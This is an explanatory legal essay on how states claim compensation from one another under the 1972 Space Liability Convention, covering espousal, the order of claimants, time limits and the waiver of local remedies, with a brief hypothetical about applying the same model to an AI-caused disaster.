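# State-to-state claims under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, and what their record predicts for AI disasters

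## How one state claims compensation from another for space damage

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, or Liability Convention, is a United Nations treaty under which states owe compensation for damage that their rockets and satellites do to other countries and their people. It opened for signature on 29 March 1972 and took effect on 1 September 1972. It sets out who must pay and how one government claims compensation from another. Only Canada has ever presented a claim under it, against the Soviet Union over the satellite Cosmos 954.

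Suppose a private company launches a rocket from Florida, and a tank from a spent stage falls on a farm in Kenya and breaks the farmer's leg. Under the Convention, the claim belongs to Kenya rather than the farmer, and Kenya may present it to the United States. If Kenya does nothing, the farmer can still sue in an American court, but neither the farmer nor the farmer's lawyer or insurer can start the treaty's procedure. Pedrazzi (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, praises the treaty's rules on who must pay but finds its main flaw in the procedure for settling claims, partly because private victims cannot start it.

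### Whose claim it is

Governments were taking up private people's losses as their own claims against other states long before spaceflight. Lawyers call this espousal, and the classic statement of the idea comes from a dispute about public utilities in Jerusalem. In January 1914 the Ottoman authorities granted a Greek subject named Mavrommatis concessions to supply the city with water and electricity (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1927). After the First World War Britain governed Palestine under a League of Nations mandate, and Greece complained that since 1921 the Palestine government, and so Britain, had wrongfully refused to recognise Mavrommatis's rights in full (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1925).

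Greece brought the *Case of the Mavrommatis Palestine Concessions* in March 1924 to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The judges first had to decide whether a quarrel that began with one man's contracts could count as a dispute between two states, and they held that it could. They wrote that a state that takes up the case of one of its subjects "is in reality asserting its own rights" (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1924), specifically its right to have other states respect international law in their treatment of its people.

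This is a legal fiction, since it was Mavrommatis who stood to lose the money. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, nevertheless based its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006) on it. *As If* (2007), an article on legal fictions in this field, quotes the official commentary to the draft: "obviously it is a fiction". The fiction is kept because individuals have only a limited capacity to assert their rights internationally, as a Commission document explains, and the state's claim is the means of enforcing a right that undoubtedly belongs to the individual.

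This help has drawbacks for the victim. If the right to claim belongs to the state, the state also decides whether to use it and whether to settle for less. Even the compensation goes to the government. The Draft Articles say that a state should consider the injured person's views where feasible and hand over what it recovers, after reasonable deductions. But they list these steps only as "recommended practice", and states have never turned the draft into a treaty.

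The Liability Convention keeps this structure but loosens it. In customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, espousal takes the form of diplomatic protection. A government can exercise diplomatic protection only for its own nationals, with exceptions for some refugees and stateless people. Article VIII of the Convention allows two other states to claim. If the state of nationality has not presented a claim, the state where the damage happened may do so. If neither has claimed or announced that it will, the state where the victim permanently resides may claim. If the falling tank also injures a Zambian worker on the farm, and Zambia makes no claim, Kenya may claim for the worker. This is hard to reconcile with the Mavrommatis idea, because the worker is not a Kenyan national. Pedrazzi expects the extension to have little practical effect. A government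 that hesitates to confront a major power for its own citizens has even less reason to do so for another country's.

A state can also make a direct claim for its own losses. If the tank wrecks a public road, Kenya can claim the cost of repairing it. If the tank leaks toxic fuel that Kenyan soldiers have to remove, Kenya can also claim the cost of the clean-up, according to the reading Canada put forward in its Cosmos 954 claim. Article VIII provides for direct and espoused claims in the same sentence, and a government may present both after one accident.

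Outside the treaty, the customary conditions of nationality and of exhausting local remedies (trying the courts of the state complained of first) apply only to espoused claims, which a state brings for injury to a national. Where a case also includes the state's own losses, the International Law Commission would require local remedies if the claim rests "preponderantly" on the injury to the national. The Convention drops the local-remedies condition, but it does not ensure that compensation reaches an injured national. Kenya keeps what it recovers for its road because it bore the cost, but the farmer is compensated for the injured leg only if Kenya passes the money on, which no article of the Convention obliges it to do. Article XII bases the amount on what would restore the person on whose behalf the state claims, even though the payment is between governments.

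### Liability without a wrongful act

The launching State owes the compensation. A launching State is any state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility from which it is launched. Damage means death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, whether the property belongs to a state, a private person, a company or an intergovernmental organisation. Liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight is absolute, so the claimant State must show that the object caused the damage but not that anyone was careless.

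These definitions matter most when a private company launches the object. The Convention does not expressly mention private launches, as Pedrazzi points out, but it covers most of them because the state whose territory the company used is a launching State. In the example, the United States therefore owes Kenya compensation for damage caused by a company's rocket, and Kenya does not have to pursue the company. If an object has several launching States, the claimant may demand the full sum from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

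Under the Convention, a launching State escapes liability for damage on the ground only to the extent it proves that the claimant State, or someone that State represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. For collisions between space objects in orbit, the claimant must prove fault. The Convention does not cover the launching State's own nationals, so an American injured in Florida by a US rocket can seek compensation only under American law. It also excludes foreigners who are helping to operate the space object, or who are near a planned launch or recovery area at the launching State's invitation.

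Lawyers distinguish this kind of liability from responsibility, which a state incurs by breaking a rule of international law. A state can be liable for damage even if the activity that caused it was lawful, as launching a satellite is. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, on which the Convention builds, contains both ideas. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and supervise. Article VII makes launching States liable for damage. Pedrazzi finds no explicit link between responsibility and liability in either treaty.

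Scholars disagree about whether liability under the Convention depends on an unlawful act. In *Space Liability*, by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, the space lawyer Stephan Hobe describes liability as the consequence of such an act. Pedrazzi thinks liability exists whether or not the conduct was wrongful, but admits that this opinion is "far from being unanimous". On this view, the treaty spreads the cost of an activity that is dangerous but benefits humanity. The Convention's text supports Pedrazzi's view. Article II requires damage caused by a space object and does not mention a breach of law. Article VI deals separately with launching states whose activities violate international law, and denies them even the narrow defence available to other launching states. There would be little point in singling those states out if every liable state had already broken the law.

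Neither of the scholars' views requires a state claiming for damage on the ground to plead a breach. Without the treaty, the claimant would have to plead one, because diplomatic protection, as the International Law Commission defines it, requires an internationally wrongful act by the other state. A government whose citizens are harmed by a lawful activity abroad, or by a foreign company's mistake, must then first find an obligation that the foreign state itself has broken.

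### The procedure from decision to award

Articles VIII to XX of the Liability Convention take a government through five steps.

1. Decide whether to claim. Article VIII says that a state "may" present a claim, so the treaty never compels it to. The government also has to check that nobody is already pursuing the same damage in the launching State's courts or under another agreement between the two states, since Article XI bars a second claim for it.

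2. Present the claim to the launching State through diplomatic channels. A government without diplomatic relations can ask another state to present it, or can go through the UN Secretary-General if both countries are UN members. The normal time limit is one year from the damage or from the identification of the launching State. It applies even if the full extent of the damage is still unknown, but the claimant may revise the figures later.

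3. Negotiate for a year. The year begins when the claimant State notifies the launching State that it has submitted its documents. The two governments can settle at any figure they like. Canada and the Soviet Union finished here.

4. Request a Claims Commission, if the year ends without a settlement. Either side may do so, and the two must then set one up. Each appoints one member within two months, and together they choose a chairman. If they have not agreed on one within four months of the request, either may ask the Secretary-General to make the choice. If one side appoints nobody, the chairman can sit alone at the other side's request.

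5. Receive an award. The Commission decides whether the claim is good and how much the launching State should pay, gives its reasons and publishes the result. It has a year from its establishment, which it may extend. The two sides share the costs equally unless it decides otherwise, and the award binds them only if they have agreed that it will.

Under these time limits, someone with a broken leg could wait about three and a half years after the tank fell for an award, and longer for payment, even without an extension. If Kenya takes the full year to present its claim and submits its documents the same day, it can request a Commission two years after the accident. Choosing a chairman can take another six months, and the Commission's work a further year. Kenya can shorten the first year by claiming sooner, but shortening the year of negotiation requires the launching State to agree to settle.

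The second step is different if an intergovernmental organisation, such as the European Space Agency, launched the object and has accepted the Convention. The claimant must then present its claim to the organisation first. Member states that are parties to the Convention share the liability, but the claimant can turn to them only if the organisation has not paid an agreed or determined sum within six months.

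These rules apply only between parties to the treaty. It had 100 parties on 1 January 2025, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The parties include the states whose hardware is most likely to fall on another country. The United States and the Soviet Union joined in 1973, India in 1979, China in 1988 and North Korea in 2016, according to the *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

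The gaps in membership are mostly among countries that might be victims. The Philippines signed in 1972 but has not yet ratified. Its delegation said in April 2026 that the treaty was before the Philippine Senate, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Outer Space*. Pedrazzi considers it uncertain whether a country outside the treaty could rely on the same rules as customary law. Even when both countries are parties, the Convention may not apply between them, because Türkiye has declared that it will apply it only to parties with which it has diplomatic relations.

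### The same route for an AI disaster

Space lawyers have already begun to consider artificial intelligence, mostly on board spacecraft. Ioana Bratu, who introduces *Space Liability*, asks who will be liable when a space object with advanced AI capabilities causes damage. Article II appears to answer this for damage on the ground, since the launching State is liable whether a person or an AI was steering.

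A harder case involves no space object, so the Convention does not cover it. A company in one country runs an AI system that disables another country's hospitals and electricity grid. People die, businesses fail, and the injured country's government spends heavily on repairs. If states had by then copied the Liability Convention for such events, the host state, where the developer is based or from which the system is run, would take the launching State's place. The injured government would have a direct claim and could choose to espouse its people's claims as well. Would the victims receive compensation through this route?

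## Deciding to take up a claim and presenting it in time

Article VIII of the Liability Convention sets the order in which governments may claim, which matters when one accident injures people from several countries. Suppose another tank from the Florida rocket comes down in a Kenyan town and injures three people: a Kenyan teacher, an Indian shopkeeper who lives there permanently, and a stateless engineer visiting from Sweden, where she is a permanent resident. Kenya, India, Sweden and the United States are all parties to the Convention.

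### Which governments may claim

Kenya may claim for the teacher and India for the shopkeeper, as their states of nationality. Under paragraph 2 of Article VIII, Kenya may also claim for the shopkeeper if India does not, because the injury happened in Kenya. Kenya may claim for the engineer straight away because she has no state of nationality to claim first. Under paragraph 3, Sweden may claim for the engineer as her state of permanent residence, but only if Kenya has neither claimed nor given notice that it intends to.

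| Victim | First in line under the Convention | Next in line | Under the 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan teacher | Kenya | Nobody | Kenya |
| Indian shopkeeper | India | Kenya | India |
| Stateless engineer | Kenya | Sweden | Sweden |

The extra claimants don't help the teacher, because Kenya is the teacher's country of nationality, the place of the accident and the teacher's home. If Kenya does not present a claim, no other government can. Most people hit by falling debris will be in the same position, which is another reason to share Pedrazzi's low expectations of the extension.

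This is a large change for the engineer, because customary law once left stateless people with no state to claim for them. In the 1931 Dickson Car Wheel case, a claims commission set up by the United States and Mexico reasoned that a state commits no international wrong by injuring a person without a nationality, so no other state may complain. The International Law Commission (2006) considers that view out of date in the commentary to its draft articles. Article 8 of the draft would let a country protect a stateless person or recognised refugee who lawfully and habitually lives there at the time of the injury and when the claim is presented. But the Commission describes this article as "progressive development" of the law, meaning it goes beyond what states have so far accepted.

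English judges have been cautious about requiring the government to act for such people. In the Al Rawi case, foreign nationals who had lived in Britain wanted the government to ask the United States to release them from Guantanamo Bay. The court held that Britain had no duty to treat them as it would treat its own nationals, according to a summary by Global Health Rights. Paragraph 3 of Article VIII would not have helped them compel a government to act either, because it allows Sweden to claim for a permanent resident without entitling the resident to insist on it.

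Letting one government claim for everybody in the town is also practical. Kenya would find it easier than India or Sweden to collect the hospital records and the wreckage, and it could put them all into one claim. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used similar reasoning in 1999, when it ordered Guinea to compensate Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for arresting the *Saiga*, a ship under the Vincentian flag, and for injury to the Ukrainian crew. The judges thought sailors would face "undue hardship" if each had to look to a different government.

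The Convention is narrower than customary law in one respect, because it excludes the launching State's nationals even if they are also nationals of another State. If the teacher were also an American citizen, Kenya could not claim for the teacher's injuries under the Convention, even if the teacher had never lived in the United States. Article 7 of the Commission's draft would let Kenya claim if the teacher's Kenyan nationality was predominant both when the injury occurred and when the claim was presented. But Kenya would then have to show that the United States had committed a wrongful act, which the Convention does not require.

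### Why a government can refuse

Under Article VIII, a state "may" present a claim, so each government in line to do so is free to decline. Customary law gives states the same choice. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's draft articles on diplomatic protection gives a state the right to exercise that protection. According to the commentary, international law imposes no duty to use this right, although a country's own law might.

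The leading authority is the *Barcelona Traction* case, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1970. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Canada protested for some years and then stopped. Belgium, whose nationals held most of the shares, sued Spain. The court rejected Belgium's claim because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada. It called a state "the sole judge to decide whether its protection will be granted", and accepted that the state might decide for political reasons unconnected with the case. People who find the protection inadequate have no remedy in international law and can only turn to their national courts.

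The judges added that a government cannot take over a claim merely because another government has given it up. It needs some independent ground. Article VIII provides one, because it allows Kenya to claim for the shopkeeper if India does not.

Mexico's government has faced this choice in 2026. Since 2024 people have recovered about two tonnes of debris, apparently from SpaceX rockets, on the coast of Tamaulipas, just south of the company's Texas launch site. Cuarto Poder's *Buscan exigir a EUA reparar daños por basura espacial* reports that researchers at the Universidad Iberoamericana think Mexico could hold the United States to account under the 1972 Convention. President Claudia Sheinbaum has kept that option open but has not used it. In July she thought that coordination with the United States had worked so far, but she did not rule out legal action (Corona, *Lanzamiento de Space X*,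 2026). By late November her government wanted to meet American aviation authorities about SpaceX's use of Mexican airspace (Reuters, *Mexico seeking talks with US on SpaceX airspace use*, 2026). On 3 December she disclosed that Mexico had proposed moving the launches and was still investigating environmental damage (Tribuna, *México pide a Estados Unidos acuerdo sobre espacio aéreo, aclara Sheinbaum*, 2026).

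A government that mainly wants the rockets to fly somewhere else can use a compensation claim as one of several bargaining tools, and the claim may be more useful as a threat than if it is actually presented. A fisherman whose nets the debris had torn would have no say in that decision.

### Asking a court to review the refusal

A victim whose government declines to take up a claim can go to court at home. Judges in several countries have been willing to check whether the government considered the victim's request properly, but very reluctant to order it to act.

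The United States was holding Feroz Abbasi, a British citizen, at Guantanamo Bay without access to any court. He and his mother asked the English courts to make the Foreign Secretary intervene, and in 2002 the Court of Appeal refused. The judges found no enforceable duty to protect a citizen abroad, according to the judgment on BAILII, a database of British and Irish case law. But because the Foreign Office had published statements about when it would consider making representations for British citizens, Abbasi could legitimately expect it to consider his request and weigh all the relevant factors. If it refused to consider the request, a court could order it to. Abbasi lost because officials had considered his case and were discussing the British detainees with the United States.

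Abbasi had wanted informal representations. The British government treats these separately from formal claims, for which the Foreign Office publishes rules. A claim under Article VIII would be formal. The government argued that its practice in both areas had no effect in domestic law, but the Court of Appeal was not persuaded. A British victim of falling debris could therefore at least argue that the Foreign Office must follow its published rules.

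A duty to consider is easy to satisfy. Kingsley Kanu went to court to get Britain to do more for his brother Nnamdi, a British national held by Nigeria. The Foreign Secretary had formed a provisional view on whether the alleged treatment violated international law, but declined to share it. A High Court judge rejected Kanu's case, which relied on *Abbasi*, according to Bindmans' *Kanu v SoS FCDA Appellants Skeleton Argument* (2023).

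South Africa's Constitutional Court gave courts a slightly larger role in *Kaunda* (2004). The applicants, South Africans imprisoned in Zimbabwe on suspicion of planning a coup in Equatorial Guinea, wanted their government to seek their release or extradition. Chief Justice Chaskalson held that they had no enforceable right to diplomatic protection, but that every citizen is entitled to request it and the government must consider the request. A court may intervene if the government refuses to consider a legitimate request or deals with it irrationally or in bad faith. If there is clear evidence of a gross human rights abuse, Chaskalson thought that a court "could" order the government to take appropriate action. (The International Law Commission's commentary misquotes this as "would", which makes the duty sound firmer than it is.) Even then, judges would not choose the form of the protection,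 because they are badly placed to decide the timing and wording of a diplomatic protest.

The result can be much the same where a constitution does impose a duty to protect. Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to make his government work harder for his release from prison. The court accepted that the government had such a duty, but left it such wide discretion that Hess lost.

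The teacher's case differs from all of these in two ways. The judges in *Abbasi* and *Kaunda* were concerned with violations of fundamental rights, whereas a lawful rocket launch that goes wrong may violate none, so a court would have less reason to press the government. But requesting money under a treaty that both countries have accepted is less delicate than telling an ally how to treat its prisoners, so a judge might find it easier to demand the government's reasons for refusing to make the request.

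In 2000, John Dugard, the Commission's rapporteur on diplomatic protection, proposed that states should have a legal duty to act for nationals who suffer the gravest breaches of international law. The general view was that it was too early for such a duty. Article 19 of the 2006 draft only recommends that states give "due consideration" to protecting a national, especially after a significant injury.

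### Who controls the settlement

A government that does claim also decides how hard to press and when to stop. Edwin Parker, who settled disagreements within a commission on American claims against Germany after the First World War, said that a nation has an "untrammeled discretion" to present a claim, withdraw it or compromise, and that its decision binds the claim's private owner. He thought a government could even return money it had already received, to prevent fraud, correct a mistake or protect the national honour.

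Governments have used this freedom at their citizens' expense. After the First World War, British civilians who had lost property to German attacks sought a share of the reparations Germany had paid to Britain. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that the government did not hold the money in trust for them.

Parker's decision also contains a passage much more favorable to victims. He wrote that if a government demands compensation for a named person and receives an award on that demand, that person is "the real owner" of the money. He did not believe that anyone could cite a case, apart from fraud or mistake, in which a government had hesitated to account for such an award. In his view, the statements about complete freedom came largely from lump-sum settlements, where one payment covers many claims and the value of each has not been fixed.

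The International Law Commission's 2006 review of state practice found the same mixture. Some countries have passed laws to distribute compensation fairly, and scholars confirm that governments generally pass it on to the injured people. However, people covered by a lump sum often receive considerably less than they claimed. In *Beaumartin v. France* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights decided that an international compensation agreement could give the injured people an enforceable right to be paid. The Commission still concluded that states do not consider themselves obliged to pass the money on, which is why Article 19 only recommends it.

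The teacher's chances may therefore depend on how Kenya words the claim. Under the Liability Convention, compensation is paid in the claimant State's currency or, if that State asks, the launching State's, unless the two governments agree on another form. The Convention does not provide for payment to individuals. If the settlement lists the teacher by name with a sum for medical costs and lost wages, Kenya would find it hard to keep that sum under Parker's reasoning. If the United States pays a single sum for all the harm in the town, Kenya has to divide it, and the three victims may receive less because some of the money is needed to repair the road. A legal adviser who wants the victims paid can help by itemising the claim from the start.

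A government can also prevent its citizens from suing for themselves. The American engineering company Dames & Moore was suing Iran for more than $3 million in payment for work on a planned nuclear power plant, and a court had seized Iranian assets in the United States to secure the money. In January 1981, as part of the deal that freed 52 American hostages in Tehran, the United States agreed to end such lawsuits and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. The company objected that the President had no power to do this.

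In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, decided that July, the US Supreme Court upheld the deal. A statute allowed the President to release the seized assets. No statute expressly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but Congress had long accepted that presidents settle citizens' claims against foreign governments. The Court kept its ruling narrow and gave weight to the fact that companies could take their claims to the tribunal instead. The agreement, however, barred the hostages from suing Iran over their captivity and gave them no tribunal for their claims.

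The Liability Convention does not oblige a claimant State to stop private lawsuits when it settles. But a launching State that pays will want no further claims, and a government with powers like the American President's could offer to end the lawsuits in return for a higher payment, if its own constitution allowed it.

### The case for and against government control

Some victims benefit from having a government handle their claim. The teacher could not easily hire American lawyers or prove which rocket the tank came from. Kenya has a space agency and diplomats, and can combine several small injuries with the damage to a road in a claim large enough to get attention. It can also leave out inflated or fraudulent claims before they weaken the honest ones. Parker also worried that if victims could freely choose which government pressed their claims, people might take a powerful country's nationality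 just for that purpose, and so turn a strong nation into "a claim agency".

Control also lets a government keep a dispute about money from damaging relations with the other country. This can suit the victim too. Chaskalson thought delicate negotiations might be the best way to secure relief, and that court proceedings and publicity could harm those negotiations.

But the same power lets a government give up the victim's claim for the sake of something it wants more. Parker accepted this when he wrote that the nation must consider "the larger interests of the whole people". Governments that depend on the launching State for aid, trade or defence have the most reason not to present a claim. Their citizens are then worst off, because a person injured at home has no other government to turn to. A government whose hospitals had failed because of a foreign AI system could be tempted to give up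 its claim in the same way.

The arguments for control are good reasons to let a government run the negotiations, but much weaker reasons to let it keep the proceeds or refuse to claim without explaining why. Kenya would lose no bargaining power in Washington if Kenyan law required it to pass the teacher's compensation on. The argument for keeping reasons secret is stronger. In *Abbasi*, the judges feared that a public statement on the legality of the detentions might undermine the talks with the United States. That concern is weaker under the Liability Convention, because a State that claims for damage on the ground is not accusing the launching State of wrongdoing.

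### Delivering the claim

Article IX requires a state to present its claim through diplomatic channels, which usually means its embassy sends a formal note to the other country's foreign ministry. A letter from a victim's lawyer would not count.

Informal talks probably would not count as presenting a claim. In its rules on nationality, the International Law Commission treats a claim as presented when a State makes its first official or formal demand, as distinct from informal contacts and enquiries. If the same test applies to the Liability Convention, a government could discuss debris with the launching State for months without having presented a claim.

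If the two countries have no diplomatic relations, the claimant may ask a third state to present the claim "or otherwise represent its interests". That wording is broad enough to let the third state negotiate as well as deliver the claim, but the third state may decline. The claimant may also present the claim through the UN Secretary-General, who has no power under Article IX to press or judge it.

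Neither alternative helps if the launching State denies that it owes the claimant anything under the treaty. Article IX exists partly for countries without diplomatic relations, but Türkiye's 2007 declaration limits the Convention to parties with which it has such relations, so other parties would have no claim against it to present. The Convention has no article on reservations, and Verdragenbank lists no objection to the declaration from any other party. Kuwait similarly declared in 1972 that ratification did not oblige it to apply the Convention to Israel.

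Joint launches limit the practical effect. Suppose a Turkish satellite launches from Florida and later falls on a house in a country that has no diplomatic relations with Türkiye. The United States is also a launching State, so the injured country can claim the full amount from the United States, which can then seek a contribution from Türkiye. If the satellite had launched from Turkish soil on a Turkish rocket, the injured country might have no other State to claim from.

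A government may also be unable to present a claim if the launching state does not recognize it. When China accepted the Convention in 1988, it stated that Taiwan's signature and ratification were illegal and void. If part of a Chinese rocket damaged property in Taiwan, China would presumably refuse a claim from Taipei, and the Secretary-General could not present it because Taiwan is not a UN member.

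### One year to claim

The time limit is simple to apply when everyone knows what fell and who launched it. If the tank hits the town on 10 March 2027 and the American company confirms the same day that the tank came from its rocket, Kenya must present its claim by 10 March 2028 under Article X. Canada presented its Cosmos 954 claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the satellite's fall.

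If nobody recognises the tank at first, the year runs from the date the launching State is identified. If Kenyan investigators trace the tank to the United States on 1 September 2028, Kenya has until 1 September 2029. The same rule applies if the damage is hidden, for example because the tank landed in a remote forest and nobody found it for two years.

Kenya cannot extend this period by investigating slowly. The year runs from the date on which a state could reasonably be expected to have learned the facts "through the exercise of due diligence", if that is earlier than the date it actually learned them. Suppose that by 1 June 2027 a public launch catalogue contained enough information to identify the tank, and a careful agency would have checked it that day. Kenya's time would have run out on 1 June 2028, three months before its investigators identified the tank.

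Two accidents show how long identification can take. Debris fell on western Uganda in May 2023, and Ugandan agencies finished their investigation only in November 2024, concluding that it most likely belonged to SpaceX. Parts of a rocket then crashed in southern Kenya on 30 December 2024. Media reports linked them to India's space agency, but the Kenya Space Agency had not officially identified the launching State when the space lawyer Arnold Agaba described both cases in McGill's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*. Uganda could not use the Liability Convention because it had not joined, but Kenya could. If Kenya made a claim, the launching State could argue that the press reports were enough to lead a diligent government to it, so the one-year period for presenting the claim began in early 2025 and not at the end of the official inquiry.

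Agaba points to two sources of help with identification. Parties to the Registration Convention, a separate UN treaty on recording space objects, can ask for assistance under it, but neither Uganda nor Kenya had joined. They could still consult the public information on launches that states give to the UN Secretary-General under a 1961 General Assembly resolution. Such records may be of little use for identifying small fragments in orbit. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) asks how a state whose satellite is hit could attribute the damage to one country's object among millions of pieces of debris. That difficulty remains even if Article X keeps the state's claim open for years.

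Mexico may already have lost a claim by waiting. If it could have identified the United States as the launching State when debris reached its beaches in 2024, the one-year period for claiming over that debris has passed. Damage from later launches has its own deadlines, which will also pass if Mexico talks about a claim without presenting one.

The time limit does not change if the damage grows, but a state that has claimed in time may revise its claim and add documents until one year after the full extent of the damage is known. Suppose the tank leaked fuel, and Kenya claims on 1 February 2028 for the three injuries and for cleaning the soil. If a survey establishes on 15 May 2030 how far the fuel has spread through the groundwater, Kenya may add the extra cost until 15 May 2031.

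If Kenya had presented nothing by 10 March 2028, it would have no claim to revise. It might argue that the polluted groundwater was new damage that it had not known about, so a new one-year period should begin. The United States would reply that Kenya knew about the leak in 2027 and had merely underestimated it. Article X does not define the line between new damage and the extent of old damage, so it is safer to present an incomplete claim early. Settling early also carries a risk, since a settlement that closes all claims from the accident would probably end Kenya's right to add the groundwater later.

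Governments that come later in Article VIII's order get no extra time. If India tells Kenya on 1 March 2028 that it will not claim for the shopkeeper, Kenya has nine days left to present a claim. Kenya can avoid this by claiming at once, because paragraph 2 requires only that India has not yet presented a claim. The text does not settle what happens if India then presents one too.

Sweden cannot claim for the engineer once Kenya has given notice that it intends to claim for her. If Kenya then lets 10 March 2028 pass without presenting a claim, neither government will be able to claim for her.

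## Why victims need not first go to the launching State's courts

Customary law normally requires victims to pursue their case through the foreign State's courts, including appeals, before their own government can take up the claim. Article XI(1) of the Liability Convention removes this requirement. Otherwise, Kenya could hardly meet a one-year deadline, because the teacher would first have to sue in Florida, lose, and appeal as far as the US Supreme Court. Article XI(2) still allows victims to sue in the launching State's courts, but a victim who does so can lose the chance of a claim under the treaty.

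### The rule in customary law

The leading case concerned shares that the United States had seized as enemy property and that belonged to Interhandel, a Swiss company. In May 1948 Switzerland asked for them back, arguing that the company was not an enemy. The State Department refused, and pointed out that non-enemy foreigners could sue for seized property in American courts. Interhandel sued in Washington that October. In January 1957 the State Department told Switzerland that the company had lost its case for good, and on 2 October Switzerland took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Twelve days later the US Supreme Court allowed the company to resume its lawsuit.

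The International Court of Justice (1959) refused to hear Switzerland's claim because the lawsuit, by then more than ten years old, was still going on. The judges called the exhaustion of local remedies "a well-established rule of customary international law". It is meant to give the state where the violation occurred a chance to remedy it through its own legal system. The judges thought the rule applied even more strongly here because the company and its government both wanted the shares returned.

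Switzerland objected that the United States had itself declared the lawsuit over, but the Court replied that this opinion had proved unfounded. It also did not matter that the American government itself, rather than a minor official, had taken the shares, because American law gave the owners adequate remedies against the government. A state that takes up a claim therefore cannot safely rely on a letter from the other state conceding that the victim has no remedies left.

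Thirty years later the United States was on the other side of the argument. Two American companies, Raytheon and Machlett, owned ELSI, an electronics manufacturer in Palermo. The city's mayor requisitioned ELSI's factory in 1968, the company went bankrupt, and the United States claimed compensation from Italy under a treaty of friendship. The treaty's article on disputes did not mention local remedies, so the American lawyers argued that the two countries had dispensed with them. A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1989) rejected this argument because it would not treat such an important rule as tacitly abandoned without words that made the intention clear.

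Italy's objection still failed, because ELSI's trustee in bankruptcy had taken essentially the same complaint to the highest level of the Italian courts, and Italy could not show that the American owners had neglected any other remedy. The chamber then rejected the American claim on its merits.

### What the treaty waives, and why

Under Article XI(1) of the Liability Convention, presenting a claim "shall not require the prior exhaustion of any local remedies". The judges in *ELSI* looked for express wording of this kind and did not find it. Gubrynowicz (2023), in *From the Sectoral Angle to the General Rules*, describes the omission of the local-remedies condition as deliberate.

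The rule that victims must first try local courts protects the state accused of mistreating a foreigner, so that state can waive it, as the International Law Commission explains in its commentary on Article 15(e) of the 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection. It can do so by treaty before any dispute arises. By joining the Convention, the United States gave up in advance its right to insist that the Kenyan teacher try its courts first. Article 17 of the draft leads to the same result, because the draft does not apply where it is inconsistent with special rules of international law.

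The best reason for the waiver is that the teacher never had anything to do with the United States. The local-remedies rule developed around people who moved abroad or did business there. In the *Salem* case, an arbitral tribunal reasoned that a foreigner must, as a rule, accept the justice of the country where he chose to live. Someone who happens to be in a Kenyan town when a tank falls on it has made no such choice.

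The International Law Commission turned this idea into a general exception. Under Article 15(c) of its draft, a victim need not exhaust local remedies if, at the date of the injury, the victim had "no relevant connection" with the state alleged to be responsible. The Commission preferred this phrase to "voluntary link", which would have required proof of the victim's intent. A tribunal would ask whether the victim was present, resident or doing business in that state, and whether the victim's conduct amounted to accepting the risk that the state's courts would decide any claim.

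Suppose the tank crushes a warehouse in Kenya whose owner also rents an office in Miami. The office has nothing to do with the accident, so this connection to the United States is probably not relevant. If the owner had signed a contract to put a satellite on the same rocket, the United States would have a better argument for sending the owner to its courts. (The test would probably also separate an AI system's users from bystanders.) Article XI(1) makes this inquiry unnecessary because it applies to every victim the Convention covers, whatever their connections.

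Without the treaty, the teacher could not be sure that the exception existed. The Commission conceded that court decisions and state practice give no clear guidance. Tribunals in the *Finnish Ships* and *Ambatielos* cases applied the local-remedies rule although the victims had no voluntary link with the state concerned. Canada did not insist on local remedies in the *Trail Smelter* case, which concerned pollution that crossed from Canada into the United States. This could support the exception, but the Commission noted that the injury may instead have been to the United States itself, or that the arbitration agreement may not have required local remedies.

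The Commission gives a fallen space object as one example of a case where requiring a victim to sue abroad would be unfair, but the June 2006 commentary on Article 15(c) cites neither the Liability Convention nor Cosmos 954. The Convention would have been ambiguous evidence anyway. Its parties may have thought that bystanders should never have to sue abroad, or they may have included Article XI(1) because they believed customary law would otherwise require bystanders to do so.

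Another reason for the waiver is the time and money that litigation takes, for which customary law makes little allowance. Under the Commission's draft, a victim must appeal to the highest court available, seeking permission if necessary, even when the chances of success are low or another appeal would be expensive. The victim must also produce the evidence in those courts, because a later international claim cannot be used to make up for a badly prepared lawsuit.

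Article 15(b) excuses a victim from waiting if the accused state is responsible for undue delay, but the draft does not define undue delay in years. Interhandel's decade in court shows how hard it can be to assign blame for a delay. The company had withheld some documents because the Swiss authorities regarded disclosing them as a crime. Article 15(d) might help a victim who faces prohibitive legal costs, but the Commission wanted tribunals to read it narrowly and described it as a development of the law, not an existing rule.

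State immunity is a weaker reason for waiving the local-remedies rule. Kerrest (2001), in *Dispute resolution mechanism for damage caused by space objects*, notes that a state cannot be sued before a foreign judge over its governmental activities. This would obstruct a Kenyan who sued the United States in Nairobi after an American military satellite fell. But under the local-remedies rule, the Kenyan would have to sue in American courts, where American law determines whether the government can be sued. If those courts would not hear the claim, customary law would already excuse the victim from going to them first. Article 15(a) of the draft makes an exception where local remedies offer no reasonable possibility of effective redress, for example because the courts have no jurisdiction.

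The Commission chose that wording as a compromise between requiring a remedy to be "obviously futile", which it thought too hard on victims, and excusing anyone without a reasonable prospect of success, which it thought too generous. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' objection that Iranian companies had not exhausted their remedies in American courts. The companies met the compromise test because those courts gave a recent federal statute priority over the treaty on which the companies relied, which left them no reasonable possibility of success.

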